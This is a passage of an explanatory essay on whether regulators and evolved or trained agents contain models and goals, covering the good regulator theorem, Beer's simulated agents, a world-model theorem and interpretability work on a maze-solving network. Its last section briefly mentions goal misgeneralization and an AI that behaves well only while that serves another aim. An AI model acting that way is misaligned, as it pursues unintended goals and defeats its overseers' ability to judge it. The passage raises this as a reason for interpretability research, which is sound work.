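An older theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seemed to leave the observer no choice about whether to ascribe a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is both successful and simple must be a model of the thing it regulates. They concluded that the brain, to the extent that it is good at keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. Beer's agent, which does its task without any model that he could find, looked like a counterexample.

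The proof concerns three quantities, namely the state of the system, the action of the regulator, and an outcome that the two jointly determine. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, so that it varies as little as possible. If the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same system state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely system states, in one of which the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions. One outcome then occurs five times in six and another once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the action that leads to the common outcome, the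 entropy falls to zero.

The best regulator may still choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby exclude this randomness as unnecessary complexity. The regulator then takes exactly one action in each state of the system, so its action is a function of that state. They use "model" to mean only this function.

The good regulator theorem proves much less than most readers would expect from its title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". It counts a regulator as a model if the regulator's state is a function of the system's state. A heater that is always on qualifies, because a function may have the same value everywhere. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, as John Wentworth pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He showed that a regulator must store a model if it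 receives information early and uses it later, it has to store as little information as possible, and later events can give it any of a wide range of tasks. The least it can store is then equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen. Beer's agent does one fixed task, so these conditions give no reason to expect a full model inside it.

Conant and Ashby's measure of success also leaves out the goal. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (177 Celsius). The thermostat gets a perfect score because its outcome never varies. Earlier in their paper, Conant and Ashby describe regulation as keeping events within a set of good ones, but they do not use that idea in the proof.

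### Agent and environment as two machines

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, returned to the set of good events but changed what counts as a model. They built on two earlier papers. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced a map from a system's physical states to beliefs that an observer may ascribe to it. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo extended the approach to systems that act. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) They asked whether the ascribed beliefs and goals are consistent with how the system physically changes, whereas Dennett asked whether the intentional stance improves our predictions.

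In the 2025 paper, agent and environment are two machines that take turns in discrete steps. The agent is in internal state x, which determines its action r(x). The environment is in state y. In response to the action it moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s, and the agent then moves to a new internal state x′:

$$(y',s)=e\big(y,\,r(x)\big)\qquad\qquad x'=u(x,s)$$

The function e determines how the environment changes, and u determines how the agent's state changes. This is Beer's coupled system in discrete time.

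The observer now chooses a good set G, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that he counts as acceptable. G can concern the environment, such as room temperature, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. Virgo and colleagues state that G is not a physical property of the system. For a robot, G may be the designer's specification, and for an animal, it may represent a biologist's hypothesis about the animal's evolutionary past.

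A regulating set R is a collection of combinations with three properties:

- It is not empty.
- It is closed under the dynamics, meaning that if the system is in R at one step, it is in R at the next.
- It lies entirely inside G.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in the good set for ever. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if such a set exists. There may be several such sets, and the observer picks one.

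From R and G he can read off two maps. The belief map assigns to each internal state x the environment states that occur together with it in R, and the normative map assigns to x those that occur together with it in G:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}\qquad\qquad \phi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in G\,\}$$

The observer describes an agent in state x as believing that the environment is somewhere in ψ(x) and wanting it to be somewhere in φ(x).

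These words would mean little if the ascribed beliefs could change arbitrarily, so Virgo and colleagues compare these beliefs with those of a careful reasoner. Suppose she knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes an action and gets a sensor reading. She can work out where each state in B would have led and cross out the resulting states that would have produced a different reading. The remaining states are her new belief. She may forget some detail and settle for a larger set, but she may not rule out a state that is still possible. The belief map is consistent if the ascribed beliefs always change as these rules allow.

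### The steps of the proof

Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator for a given G and R exactly when the belief map is consistent, at least one internal state has a non-empty belief, and every belief lies within the corresponding goal. Each condition matches one property of R.

The main step is to show that closure and consistency are equivalent. Let x be an internal state and y any environment state in ψ(x). By the definition of the belief map, (x, y) is in R. One step takes it to (x′, y′). If R is closed, (x′, y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(x′). Every environment state that the reasoner could not yet rule out is therefore one the agent "believes" possible in its new state, as consistency requires. The same argument in reverse shows that consistency implies closure.

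The other two links follow directly. R has a member exactly when some internal state has a non-empty belief. R lies inside G exactly when, for every x, each environment state in ψ(x) is also in φ(x), that is, when the agent always believes that its goal is being met.

Every good regulator therefore has a model, in the sense that an observer can consistently ascribe one to it. Because the proof does not depend on what the agent is made of or how complicated it is, it applies to all regulators, but the ascribed model may be trivial.

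### A heater and a thermostat

Suppose a heater has one internal state and adds one degree to a room at every step, while the room loses one degree through its walls, so the temperature never changes. An observer declares 18 to 22 degrees to be good. A room that starts at 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees stays there, so these five temperatures form a regulating set and the heater counts as a good regulator. Since the heater has only one internal state, it has only one belief, "the room is between 18 and 22 degrees", which never changes.

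If the observer had declared 30 degrees to be good, the heater would have been a good regulator of that as well. The same is true of any good set that contains at least one temperature. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has no sensors and no changing state but holds the door where its owner wants it. They call the interpretation of such an object as an agent with a model trivial because, although it is consistent, the ascribed belief never depends on anything the object does.

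Now replace the heater with a thermostat that has two internal states, on and off. When it is on it adds two degrees, so the room warms by one degree per step, and when it is off the room cools by one. After each change the thermostat gets one of three readings: "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. It switches on when the reading is cold, switches off when it is warm, and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts switched on in a room at 19 degrees, it goes through four combinations and returns to the beginning:

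| Thermostat | Room now | Room next | Reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Fine | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Fine | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

If the observer calls 19 to 21 degrees good, the four combinations are the only regulating set. The ascribed belief is "19 or 20" when the thermostat is on and "20 or 21" when it is off. These beliefs respond to evidence. Starting from "19 or 20" with the heat on, the careful reasoner expects 20 or 21 next. If the reading is warm, she concludes that the room is at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its ascribed belief becomes "20 or 21", which includes 21. If the reading is fine, she concludes that the room is at exactly 20, but the thermostat stays on and its ascribed belief is still "19 or 20", which is less precise than hers.

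Both the thermostat's beliefs and whether it is ever mistaken depend on the observer's choice of good set. Suppose the thermostat is on and someone opens a window, which drops the room to 16 degrees. On the description above, its belief, "19 or 20", is now false, and it then gets a cold reading that would be impossible if the belief were true. If the observer had instead accepted anything from 15 to 25 degrees and taken the largest regulating set, the belief for the on state would be "15 to 24", and the thermostat would have made no mistake. Marstaller and colleagues took error as a mark of representation, but here error depends on the description.

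### What becomes of the counterexamples

On this account, Beer's agent and others like it no longer refute the claim that every good regulator has a model. An observer can still ascribe a model to an agent that does its task mainly by relying on the world around it, but the model will be trivial or nearly so. Virgo and colleagues give a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects as the opposite extreme. The beliefs ascribed to her would change with each clue and reflect what she knows about the case. They expect most agents of Beer's kind to fall in between, although they do not work out the beliefs of any particular agent.

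The definitions suggest roughly how to do such a calculation for the circle-catcher. An observer could let R contain every combination of neural state, object shape and object position that occurs in a successful trial. The belief for a neural state would then be the list of objects and positions that can occur with it. If some neural states occur only when the agent is under a diamond, an agent in one of them "believes" that there is a diamond above it. The agent's model would probably not be trivial, because interneuron activity must at some point differ with width.

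This result is more useful than saying only that the agent has a model, because it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree. But there is no general measure of that degree yet. Virgo and colleagues say that much remains to be worked out about triviality and about how closely an agent is "intertwined" with its environment.

Their definition of regulation is also weaker than the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal, because it requires only a single starting point from which things stay good. If an open window cools the heater's room from 20 to 17 degrees, the room stays at 17, whereas the thermostat returns to its cycle from any temperature. Heylighen's definition requires recovery from disturbances, so it would exclude the heater.

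### Whether the ascription explains anything

If an observer can ascribe any goal to a heater, doing so seems to explain nothing about it. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer has to choose an interpretation, but deny that the choice is arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. The thermostat is an example. Every starting point leads into the same cycle of four combinations, so a good set has to contain all four, and an observer cannot consistently say that this thermostat keeps the room at 25 degrees.

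However, the cycle only rules out good sets that are too small. The observer may say that the thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees, or between 0 and 40, or that its only goal is to keep the room below 30, and all these descriptions fit. A goal that the observer chose from so many cannot explain why the thermostat switched on at a particular moment, and the table above explains that completely without a goal.

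A goal may still explain why a thermostat is on the wall and why its thresholds are 19 and 21, since somebody wanted the room at about 20 degrees. Similarly, Beer's scoring formula explains why his agent's 47 parameters have the values they do. These are good explanations, but they rest on facts about a designer or a history of selection. Those facts hold whatever a later observer says, so the view that an observer ascribes the goal is least convincing in the cases where citing a goal explains the most.

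### What would make one good set better than another

The narrowest good set that works gives a description that always fits perfectly but never helps anyone predict something new. For the thermostat, this set is the cycle itself, and the goal becomes "do exactly what you do", which is the rock's goal in McGregor and colleagues' construction.

Another approach compares the system with what would happen if the agent were switched off. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, calls a regulator good if the record of what it regulates has a shorter complete description with the regulator on than with it off. He proved that the larger this difference, the less plausible it is that the regulator and the world share no structure. In a real house, the weather makes the temperature wander. A thermostat turns this into a short, regular cycle, but a heater that is always on shifts the irregular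 record upwards. Ruffini's criterion would therefore separate the two, which the 2025 theorem does not. The criterion would not identify a target, because a room held at 177 degrees has as short a description as one held at 20. The observer also has to choose which record to examine, and Ruffini warns against choosing one that is already simple when the regulator is off.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), compute the probability, for a particular observer, that a system is an agent. This probability depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently the observer can explain the system as an agent or as a device. The approach is faithful to Dennett and makes the observer's role explicit.

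Some biologists and philosophers want to remove the observer altogether. They hold that one good set is special, namely the states in which the organism still exists. A bacterium that fails to keep its chemistry going is no longer there to have other goals, so its survival matters to it whatever anyone thinks. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues along these lines. It grants that regulation requires an internal model, but denies that containing one gives a thermostat agency or norms of its own. In its account, these depend on a metabolism. This view may well be right about bacteria, but like Heylighen's requirement of an energy supply, it excludes Beer's simulated agents.

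In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a test that does not depend on what the system is made of. He considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sensations. A physiologist who described each mechanism would find nothing common to all these behaviours and unique to them. But they all get food, and an observer who leaves out this goal misses a pattern useful for prediction. A thermostat has one mechanism, which already accounts for everything it does, so ascribing a goal to it adds nothing. The circle-catcher is close to the thermostat, since one network with one pattern of scanning produces all its catches. Bennett's condition seems the most promising of these tests, because it ties the value of ascribing a goal to something a researcher could check.

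None of the tests settles whether a goal is stored inside the agent, and the 2025 theorem does not address that question. Agent B, for example, drives to the position stored in it, here 5. Suppose the lamp may stand anywhere, and an observer declares it good for Agent B to be beside the lamp. The agent stays beside the lamp only if the lamp stands at 5, so under the theorem the stored 5 counts as a belief that the lamp is at 5. If the observer instead declares it good for the agent to be at whatever position it has stored, the same 5 counts as part of its goal. Under either description, Agent B drives to the new position if he overwrites the stored number.

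## Whether the account holds for memory, learning and several goals

Beer's circle-catcher does only one job and can see the relevant object for most of each trial, so it is a favourable case for an explanation based on constant interaction between agent and environment. An agent cannot rely only on what it currently senses if the object has disappeared or the correct response has changed since last time. Beer and his colleagues evolved agents for several tasks of this kind. Dynamical systems theory seems able to describe all of them, but the coupling between agent and environment explains less in some than in others.

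### Moving without sight

After their one-legged walker, Gallagher and Beer studied an agent that goes blind as soon as it moves. A small square falls straight down, up to 110 units to one side of the agent, and the agent has to be underneath it when it lands. The agent has fifteen distance sensors, and two motors instead of a leg. When its speed passes a very low threshold, all the sensors drop to zero and stay there until the trial ends, so the agent can watch the square only until it starts moving.

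Two of the three runs of evolution produced agents that did this fairly well. On 2,000 random trials they typically missed by about 12 and 15 units, while the two best walkers, which could see throughout, missed by about 3. The less accurate agent seemed to have memorised a few positions and could not stop between them, while the other could reach most places in its range. Both agents watched the object for a while, then set off with a single burst of motor activity that died away as they reached the spot.

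Gallagher and Beer left open whether a neuron or a group of neurons represented the remembered position, but part of the answer follows from the design of the task. Once the sensors are off, the network receives no input, so the motor output depends only on the network's state at that moment. That state determines how far the agent will travel, and it varies with where the object was. It is therefore the kind of stand-in for an absent object that Clark and Toribio had in mind, regardless of how many neurons are involved.

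The two-way coupling also disappears during the journey. The network still moves the body, but the body's position no longer affects the network. We can describe the network, perhaps completely, as a dynamical system relaxing towards rest, but the interaction between agent and environment no longer explains why the agent stops where it does.

Even so, the blind agent does not pursue a destination as Agent B does. If a gust of wind pushed it 20 units sideways mid-journey, it would stop 20 units from the right place, because nothing in its network registers where it is. Agent B's position gauge would register the change, and the agent would correct for it. The blind agent's internal state specifies a distance to travel. This memory does what a representation should do, but the agent would not reach its destination if disturbed.

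### An object out of view

In 2000, Slocum, Downey and Beer introduced the task of catching two falling objects, and Goldenberg and colleagues later analysed it. The first object lands while the second is still falling. In 39% of random trials the second is out of view at that moment, so the agent has to start moving towards an object it cannot see.

An agent can solve many of these trials without any memory of the second object by continuing in the direction it was already moving until that object comes into view. This strategy works in 78% of the trials where the object is out of view, and fails in the rest, which make up 8.4% of all trials. One agent with four interneurons seems to have relied on a version of it. That agent caught both objects in 97% of the non-trivial trials that the strategy could solve, but in only 46% of those where it would have had to turn back.

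The best agent succeeded in 99% of trials. The trick alone could not have achieved more than 91.6%, so the agent must have retained something about the object it could no longer see. One bit of memory, left or right, might be enough in many trials, because if the agent set off towards the correct side, the object would usually come back into view and the agent could then steer by sight. The blind agent's memory, by contrast, had to determine the whole distance.

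The results for networks of different sizes fit this. Goldenberg and colleagues ran evolution sixteen times for each number of interneurons, and the best agent with two interneurons performed as well as the best with eight, ten or twelve. The best agent did clearly worse only when there were no interneurons and the sensors drove the motors directly. Smaller networks did worse on average, which suggests that two interneurons are enough for the task but evolution finds the solution less often. They analysed the task and the agents' mistakes, but did not trace the memory to particular neurons.

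### Learning which food is edible

In these two tasks the agent must remember an object. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, evolved networks that must remember a rule and change it when it stops working. There are two foods with different smells. Only the first is edible in environment A, and only the second in environment B. The agent smells a food, opens its mouth or keeps it closed, and after a delay receives a positive signal if it acted correctly and a negative one if it did not. The environment can switch between trials without warning.

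No smell indicates which environment the agent is in. An agent that always responds to a smell in the same way scores 50% on random sequences, and so does one that repeats rewarded actions and drops punished ones but ignores the smell. To do better, the agent has to combine the last smell, its action and the result. After a mistake with the first food, it also has to change its response to the second food without having tried it.

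These networks learned even though the connections between their neurons stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. Only the neurons' activity could change, whereas learning is usually explained by experience changing the strength of connections. In eight of ten runs, evolution produced good learners with just three neurons and 21 parameters. This required gradually longer sequences of trials and a scoring scheme that ignored the first trial. The best network scored 99.97% on sequences of ten trials, each with one switch of environment, and also handled sequences of up to fifty trials.

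Phattanasri and colleagues looked for attractors with the input held constant, as Beer did with the circle-catcher. With no input, the network has two. Suppose its state is near the first one in environment A. When the first food's smell arrives, the network opens the mouth, and the positive signal that follows leaves the state in the first attractor's basin. Then the environment switches to B. The network opens the mouth to the same smell, but now the signal is negative. Under a negative signal the network has only one attractor, and the state moves towards it. When the signal ends, the state is in the second attractor's basin. The next time that smell arrives, the network starts from a different state and keeps the mouth closed.

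The network therefore stores the type of environment through the basin of attraction its state occupies. This is the same mechanism as the one-neuron memory, on a slightly larger scale. The state often does not reach an attractor before the next input arrives, so the response to a smell is usually a transient, and the basin only determines where the transient begins.

Coupling matters much more here than for the blind agent. Whether the signal is positive or negative depends on both the environment and what the agent has just done, and the signal then changes how the agent acts next. A researcher who recorded the network's inputs but not its actions could not tell which environment had caused a negative signal.

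### Finite-state machines

The same network can also be described as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them as each input arrives. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after they push through. Phattanasri and colleagues recorded the network's state at the end of every smell and every reinforcement signal, and found that the states fell into separate clusters. They treated each cluster as one state of the machine. The machine they extracted has eight states, four for each environment, and two of the eight are redundant. All the successful networks of this kind reduced to the same minimal machine, though each had its own dynamics.

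Van Gelder presented the computational and the centrifugal governor as rivals, but here the dynamical and computational descriptions apply to the same network. The computational description, a state machine, is the less complete of the two. Phattanasri and colleagues stress that it only summarises how the network normally operates, and that the network may be able to hold some of the machine's states only for a while. The machine also can't be used to predict what will happen after an unusual disturbance. But its structure matches the structure of the task, which makes it easy to see why the network succeeds.

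That match may come from the task. In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer evolved networks to associate food with a temperature, again with fixed connections. When the temperatures came from a small set, the best networks behaved like finite-state machines. When the temperature could take any value in a range, they could not extract a finite-state machine but could extract a continuous one. A network that learns over a continuous range needs a state that can vary smoothly with the temperature it has learned. Such a state is closer to a stored quantity than a choice between two basins is.

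Arnold, Suzuki and Arita go further and argue that some kinds of learning push evolution towards representations. Selection for behaviour alone does not penalise a tangled network, but selection for the ability to improve how an agent learns does. Only an agent whose internal structure lines up with the structure of its environment can meet a simple change outside with a simple change inside. The three-neuron network shows a little of this order, since a switch of environment corresponds to one crossing between two basins. But it is one very simple case, and evolution did not select it for improving how it learns.

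Phattanasri and colleagues also let the connections change, using a rule that strengthens a connection when its two neurons have similar activity. Evolution failed every time with four or five neurons and succeeded in two of fifteen runs with six. In the best of these networks, the connections changed about as quickly as the neurons' activity, so they acted like additional neurons and did not build up a record over several trials. When the connections were forced to change more slowly, no network fully succeeded. Where a network stores a memory therefore depends on what evolution happened to use. An investigator who assumed that learning must be in the connections would have looked in the wrong place in the three-neuron network.

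### Comparing two sizes

Beer's talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* describes a further task, in which an agent sees two objects fall one after the other. It must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so it has to act on a relation between an object that is present and one that is absent. A fixed boundary between narrow and wide, like that of the circle-catcher, would not work, because the agent may have to catch an object on one trial and avoid the same object on the next.

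In 2015 Beer and Williams analysed one such agent with two sets of tools. With the first, information theory, they measured how much information each neuron carried about the size of the first object at each moment. The agent only watches the first object fall, and once that object has gone, only the agent's neurons retain a trace of its size. The measure shows which neurons still carry this information when the second object appears.

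The second tool was dynamical analysis. Beer and Williams again found the attractors the network would have if its input stayed fixed, and tracked how these changed over the trial. Early in the second object's fall there is one attractor, and the network's state moves towards it in every trial. Later there are two, and the trials divide between them, some ending in a catch and others in avoidance. The first object's size influences the outcome because it affects where the network's state is when the paths divide.

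One neuron carries the most information about the objects' relative size while the catching and avoiding trajectories are furthest apart. Beer and Williams regard informational and dynamical explanations as complementary. The two are also used to answer different questions, because the information measure compares many trials with different sizes, while a trajectory belongs to a single trial. An observer who watched the neuron in only one trial would see its output but could not tell how much information it carried.

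Other agents solve the same task differently. Beer reports that "both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolve". For example, an agent that is allowed to move while the first object is present could come to rest further to the side after a large object than after a small one. Its position would then encode the first object's size, and the second object would approach from an angle that depended on that position. Someone who examined only the neurons might find no trace of the first object's size until the second object came into view.

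This agent partly resolves the doubt about width in the circle-catcher. Beer and Williams searched the neurons systematically for information about size and found an internal state that varies with a past size and influences a later decision. Most cognitive scientists would call that state a representation, but it represents the first object rather than an outcome, so the agent provides no new evidence about goals.

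### Why a constant goal needs no variable

Each of these agents has a single purpose throughout its life. The learner's rule changes, but the learner is always trying to eat what is edible. This fixed purpose matters more to the question of goals than whether the agents have memories.

A thermostat that only ever has to keep a room at 20 degrees needs no dial, because the manufacturer can build that number into the length of a metal strip. Nothing in the device varies with the target, because the target never changes. A thermostat for rooms at different temperatures needs a part that can be in one state for 18 degrees and another for 22. The same holds for evolved agents. Beer's circle-catcher always had the same goal, so evolution could build it into the network's 47 parameters, and no neuron needed to carry it. We should therefore expect his failure to find a stored goal in the network,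 and it tells us little about agents that have several goals.

What an agent does at any moment depends on its internal state (including connection strengths, if they can change), the position and condition of its body, and the input it receives from outside. Suppose an agent starts from the same place with a red lamp and a blue lamp lit, and reliably goes to whichever one we ask for. At least one of those three things must differ between the red and blue cases. Otherwise, the agent would do the same thing both times or vary only at random. Phattanasri and colleagues make the corresponding point about learning, that if an animal's behaviour in nearly identical circumstances changes with experience, something inside the animal has changed.

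The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrow because it does not establish where the difference lies. If we switch lamps on and off along the line, Agent A will serve several goals while nothing inside it changes except its sensor readings. The goal is then in the input and disappears when the lamp is switched off. If the agent must continue toward a goal after the input has gone, the difference has to be in its body or its network. The three-neuron learner keeps its rule in this way through the interval between trials, when it receives no input.

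The argument also doesn't show that the difference stands for an end state. Agent A could have two sets of sensors, one for red light and one for blue, and an internal switch that determines which set drives the motors. The switch varies with the goal, and flipping it changes where the agent goes, but it doesn't store a location. With the red lamp at 3 and the blue lamp at 9, the agent goes to 3 or 9 depending on the switch. If the switch is set to red and we move the red lamp to 14, the agent goes to 14 without any change to the switch. The switch selects which lamp the agent responds to, and the lamp's position determines where the agent goes.

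Setting the switch half-way shows how it differs from a stored destination. If we change the number stored in Agent B from 3 to 6, it travels to 6, midway between the lamps. If we set the switch half-way, so that each set of sensors drives the motors at half strength, the midpoint is an unstable equilibrium, and the agent with the switch ends up very close to one lamp or the other, depending on which side of 6 it starts. Turning the switch from red to blue creates an attractor near the blue lamp in one bifurcation, then removes the one near the red lamp in another.

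The difference may also be hard to find. Phattanasri and colleagues describe a model of the leech's bending reflex in which retraining changed every connection very slightly, which would be extremely difficult to detect in a real animal. They also cite the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose gill-withdrawal reflex is the textbook case of learning at a single synapse. Later recordings showed that the activity of hundreds of neurons changed as well. Something must vary with an agent's goal, but it could be a slight shift spread across the whole network.

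In some simulations with fully recurrent networks, evolution produced a single "command neuron" that switches the network between radically different modes of behaviour. This neuron responds to the agent's position if the agent can sense it, and otherwise relies on an evolved short-term memory. Agmon and Beer (2014) also evolved agents that switch between actions. A command neuron is as good a candidate for a localized switch as any in these small networks, but like the switch in Agent A, it may only select a way of behaving, with the surroundings determining the outcome.

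### A theorem about agents that can reach many goals

Agents with one goal may do without an internal model, but this becomes harder as the number of goals grows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit internal representations of it. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works.

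Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with a fixed probability. Every state is reachable from every other. A simple goal is to be in some state now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of them is the depth of the goal. Some goals can be met by any one of several sequences.

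The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume that this rule is deterministic and that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. They make no assumption about how the agent works inside or how it learned. By "world model" they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular new state, the agent's responses determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

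$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of depth 10, and at most 0.075 at depth 100. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error would be at most 0.071 if it could do so at depth 1,000.

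The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens 7 times in 10 when pushed, and closes again afterwards. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. It should press the button for whichever result is more likely:

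| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The choice changes from red to green at k = 7, so we can estimate the proportion as 7/10 without pushing the door ourselves. A less competent robot may choose wrongly, but only where the two chances are close. In this example, none of its choices could change unless it fell more than a third short of the best possible performance. With more pushes, the estimate approaches the true proportion.

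The argument depends on these assumptions. The robot can always return to the closed door and try again because every state is reachable from every other, and it knows whether the door opened because it sees the state. Since it does not choose at random, a single choice reveals which bet it treats as better. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and shows that agents which choose partly at random, or cannot see everything, also contain a model, though randomness makes the estimate of it less accurate. The paper also shows that agents need only be competent at a narrower class of goals to contain one.

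Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A second theorem covers agents that only have to bring about results at the very next step. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal of this kind even though the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. To reach one of two states immediately, it only needs to know which action is best, and the proof constructs an optimal agent that behaves the same way whatever the probability of a given transition. The need for a model comes from having many goals that take several steps.

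The main theorem is stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it concerns models of the environment, not goals. The agent in the theorem receives its goal from outside, as one of the two inputs to its rule. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems that involve the same three elements. Planning derives behaviour from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and an environment. Their theorem infers the environment from behaviour and goals. Since goals are among its premises, it cannot show that an agent contains one.

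The theorem also does not specify what form the model takes. It concerns the agent's responses to every goal in the class, and a table of those responses would contain a model in the same sense, because anyone could recover the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. To show that some part of a network holds the model, a researcher would still have to examine the network's internals.

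The theorem does not apply to Beer's agents because nobody can give them a goal. The circle-catcher cannot be told to catch diamonds, and the three-neuron learner adapts to two environments but has the same purpose in both. Even when an agent does take instructions, the theorem does not require it to store them, because the agent's rule receives the goal again at every step. If the instruction came only once and then disappeared, the argument from varying goals would apply, and the agent would have to store the goal in its network, its body or a mark it had left in the world until the task was done.

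## What searches for goals inside trained networks have found

Beer looked for a goal inside his circle-catcher to test a theory of the mind. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, look for goals inside much larger networks because behaviour can be a poor guide to what a system will do next. A network may do well throughout training and then competently pursue something else in new surroundings, a failure called goal misgeneralization. It might also behave well only while that serves some other aim. A system that fails at a task may be directed at the right outcome but unable to bring it about. If researchers could read the goal directly, they could catch some of these problems before anyone relied on the system.

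### What the search assumes

Researchers who search for a goal inside a network assume that the goal is there, that it has an identifiable location, and that it causes the behaviour. Any of these assumptions can be false. Agent A's lamp is outside the agent, the circle-catcher's purpose is spread over its parameters, and a neuron's activity can vary with an agent's destination without affecting where the agent goes.

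A goal might be stored in the weights, which normally stay fixed after training, or in the activations, the outputs of the network's units as it runs. Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some quantity from the activations. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, and neither does a high value of Marstaller and colleagues' R. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), information about the future that a probe finds in a language model may reflect anticipation, or may just be useful for predicting the current word. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers also overwrite the activations.

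An edit that redirects an agent does not by itself show that the researcher has found its goal. In Agent B, the gauge reading represents a fact about the world, the stored 5 is the goal, and the difference between them sets the next action. If Agent B also estimated its chance of arriving before its battery ran out, that estimate would be a value, meaning a prediction of how well things will go. Overwriting the gauge reading, the stored number or the difference would send Agent B somewhere else.

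Probes have a similar problem. As long as Agent B's destination is always 5, its gauge reading determines its distance from the destination. A probe for "distance to the goal" would then succeed using only the gauge reading, and would fail as soon as someone changed the stored number.

### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area of squares in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

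Mini and colleagues tried to predict which route the network would take in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide at some square. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the predictions even after they allowed for the number of steps, so the network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

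About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues picked out eleven channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

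The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a large positive value. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored such edits by the average probability that the network assigned to each correct move on the way to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner.

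Mini and colleagues concluded that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". Their edits are good evidence that the channels affect where the network goes, but the channels are better described as representing a fact about the world, the location of the cheese. The network receives the whole maze as input at every step, and the activations move when someone moves the cheese. An edit therefore does roughly what a false sensor reading would do to Agent A. It changes where the cheese appears to be but leaves the rule that sends the network towards cheese unchanged.

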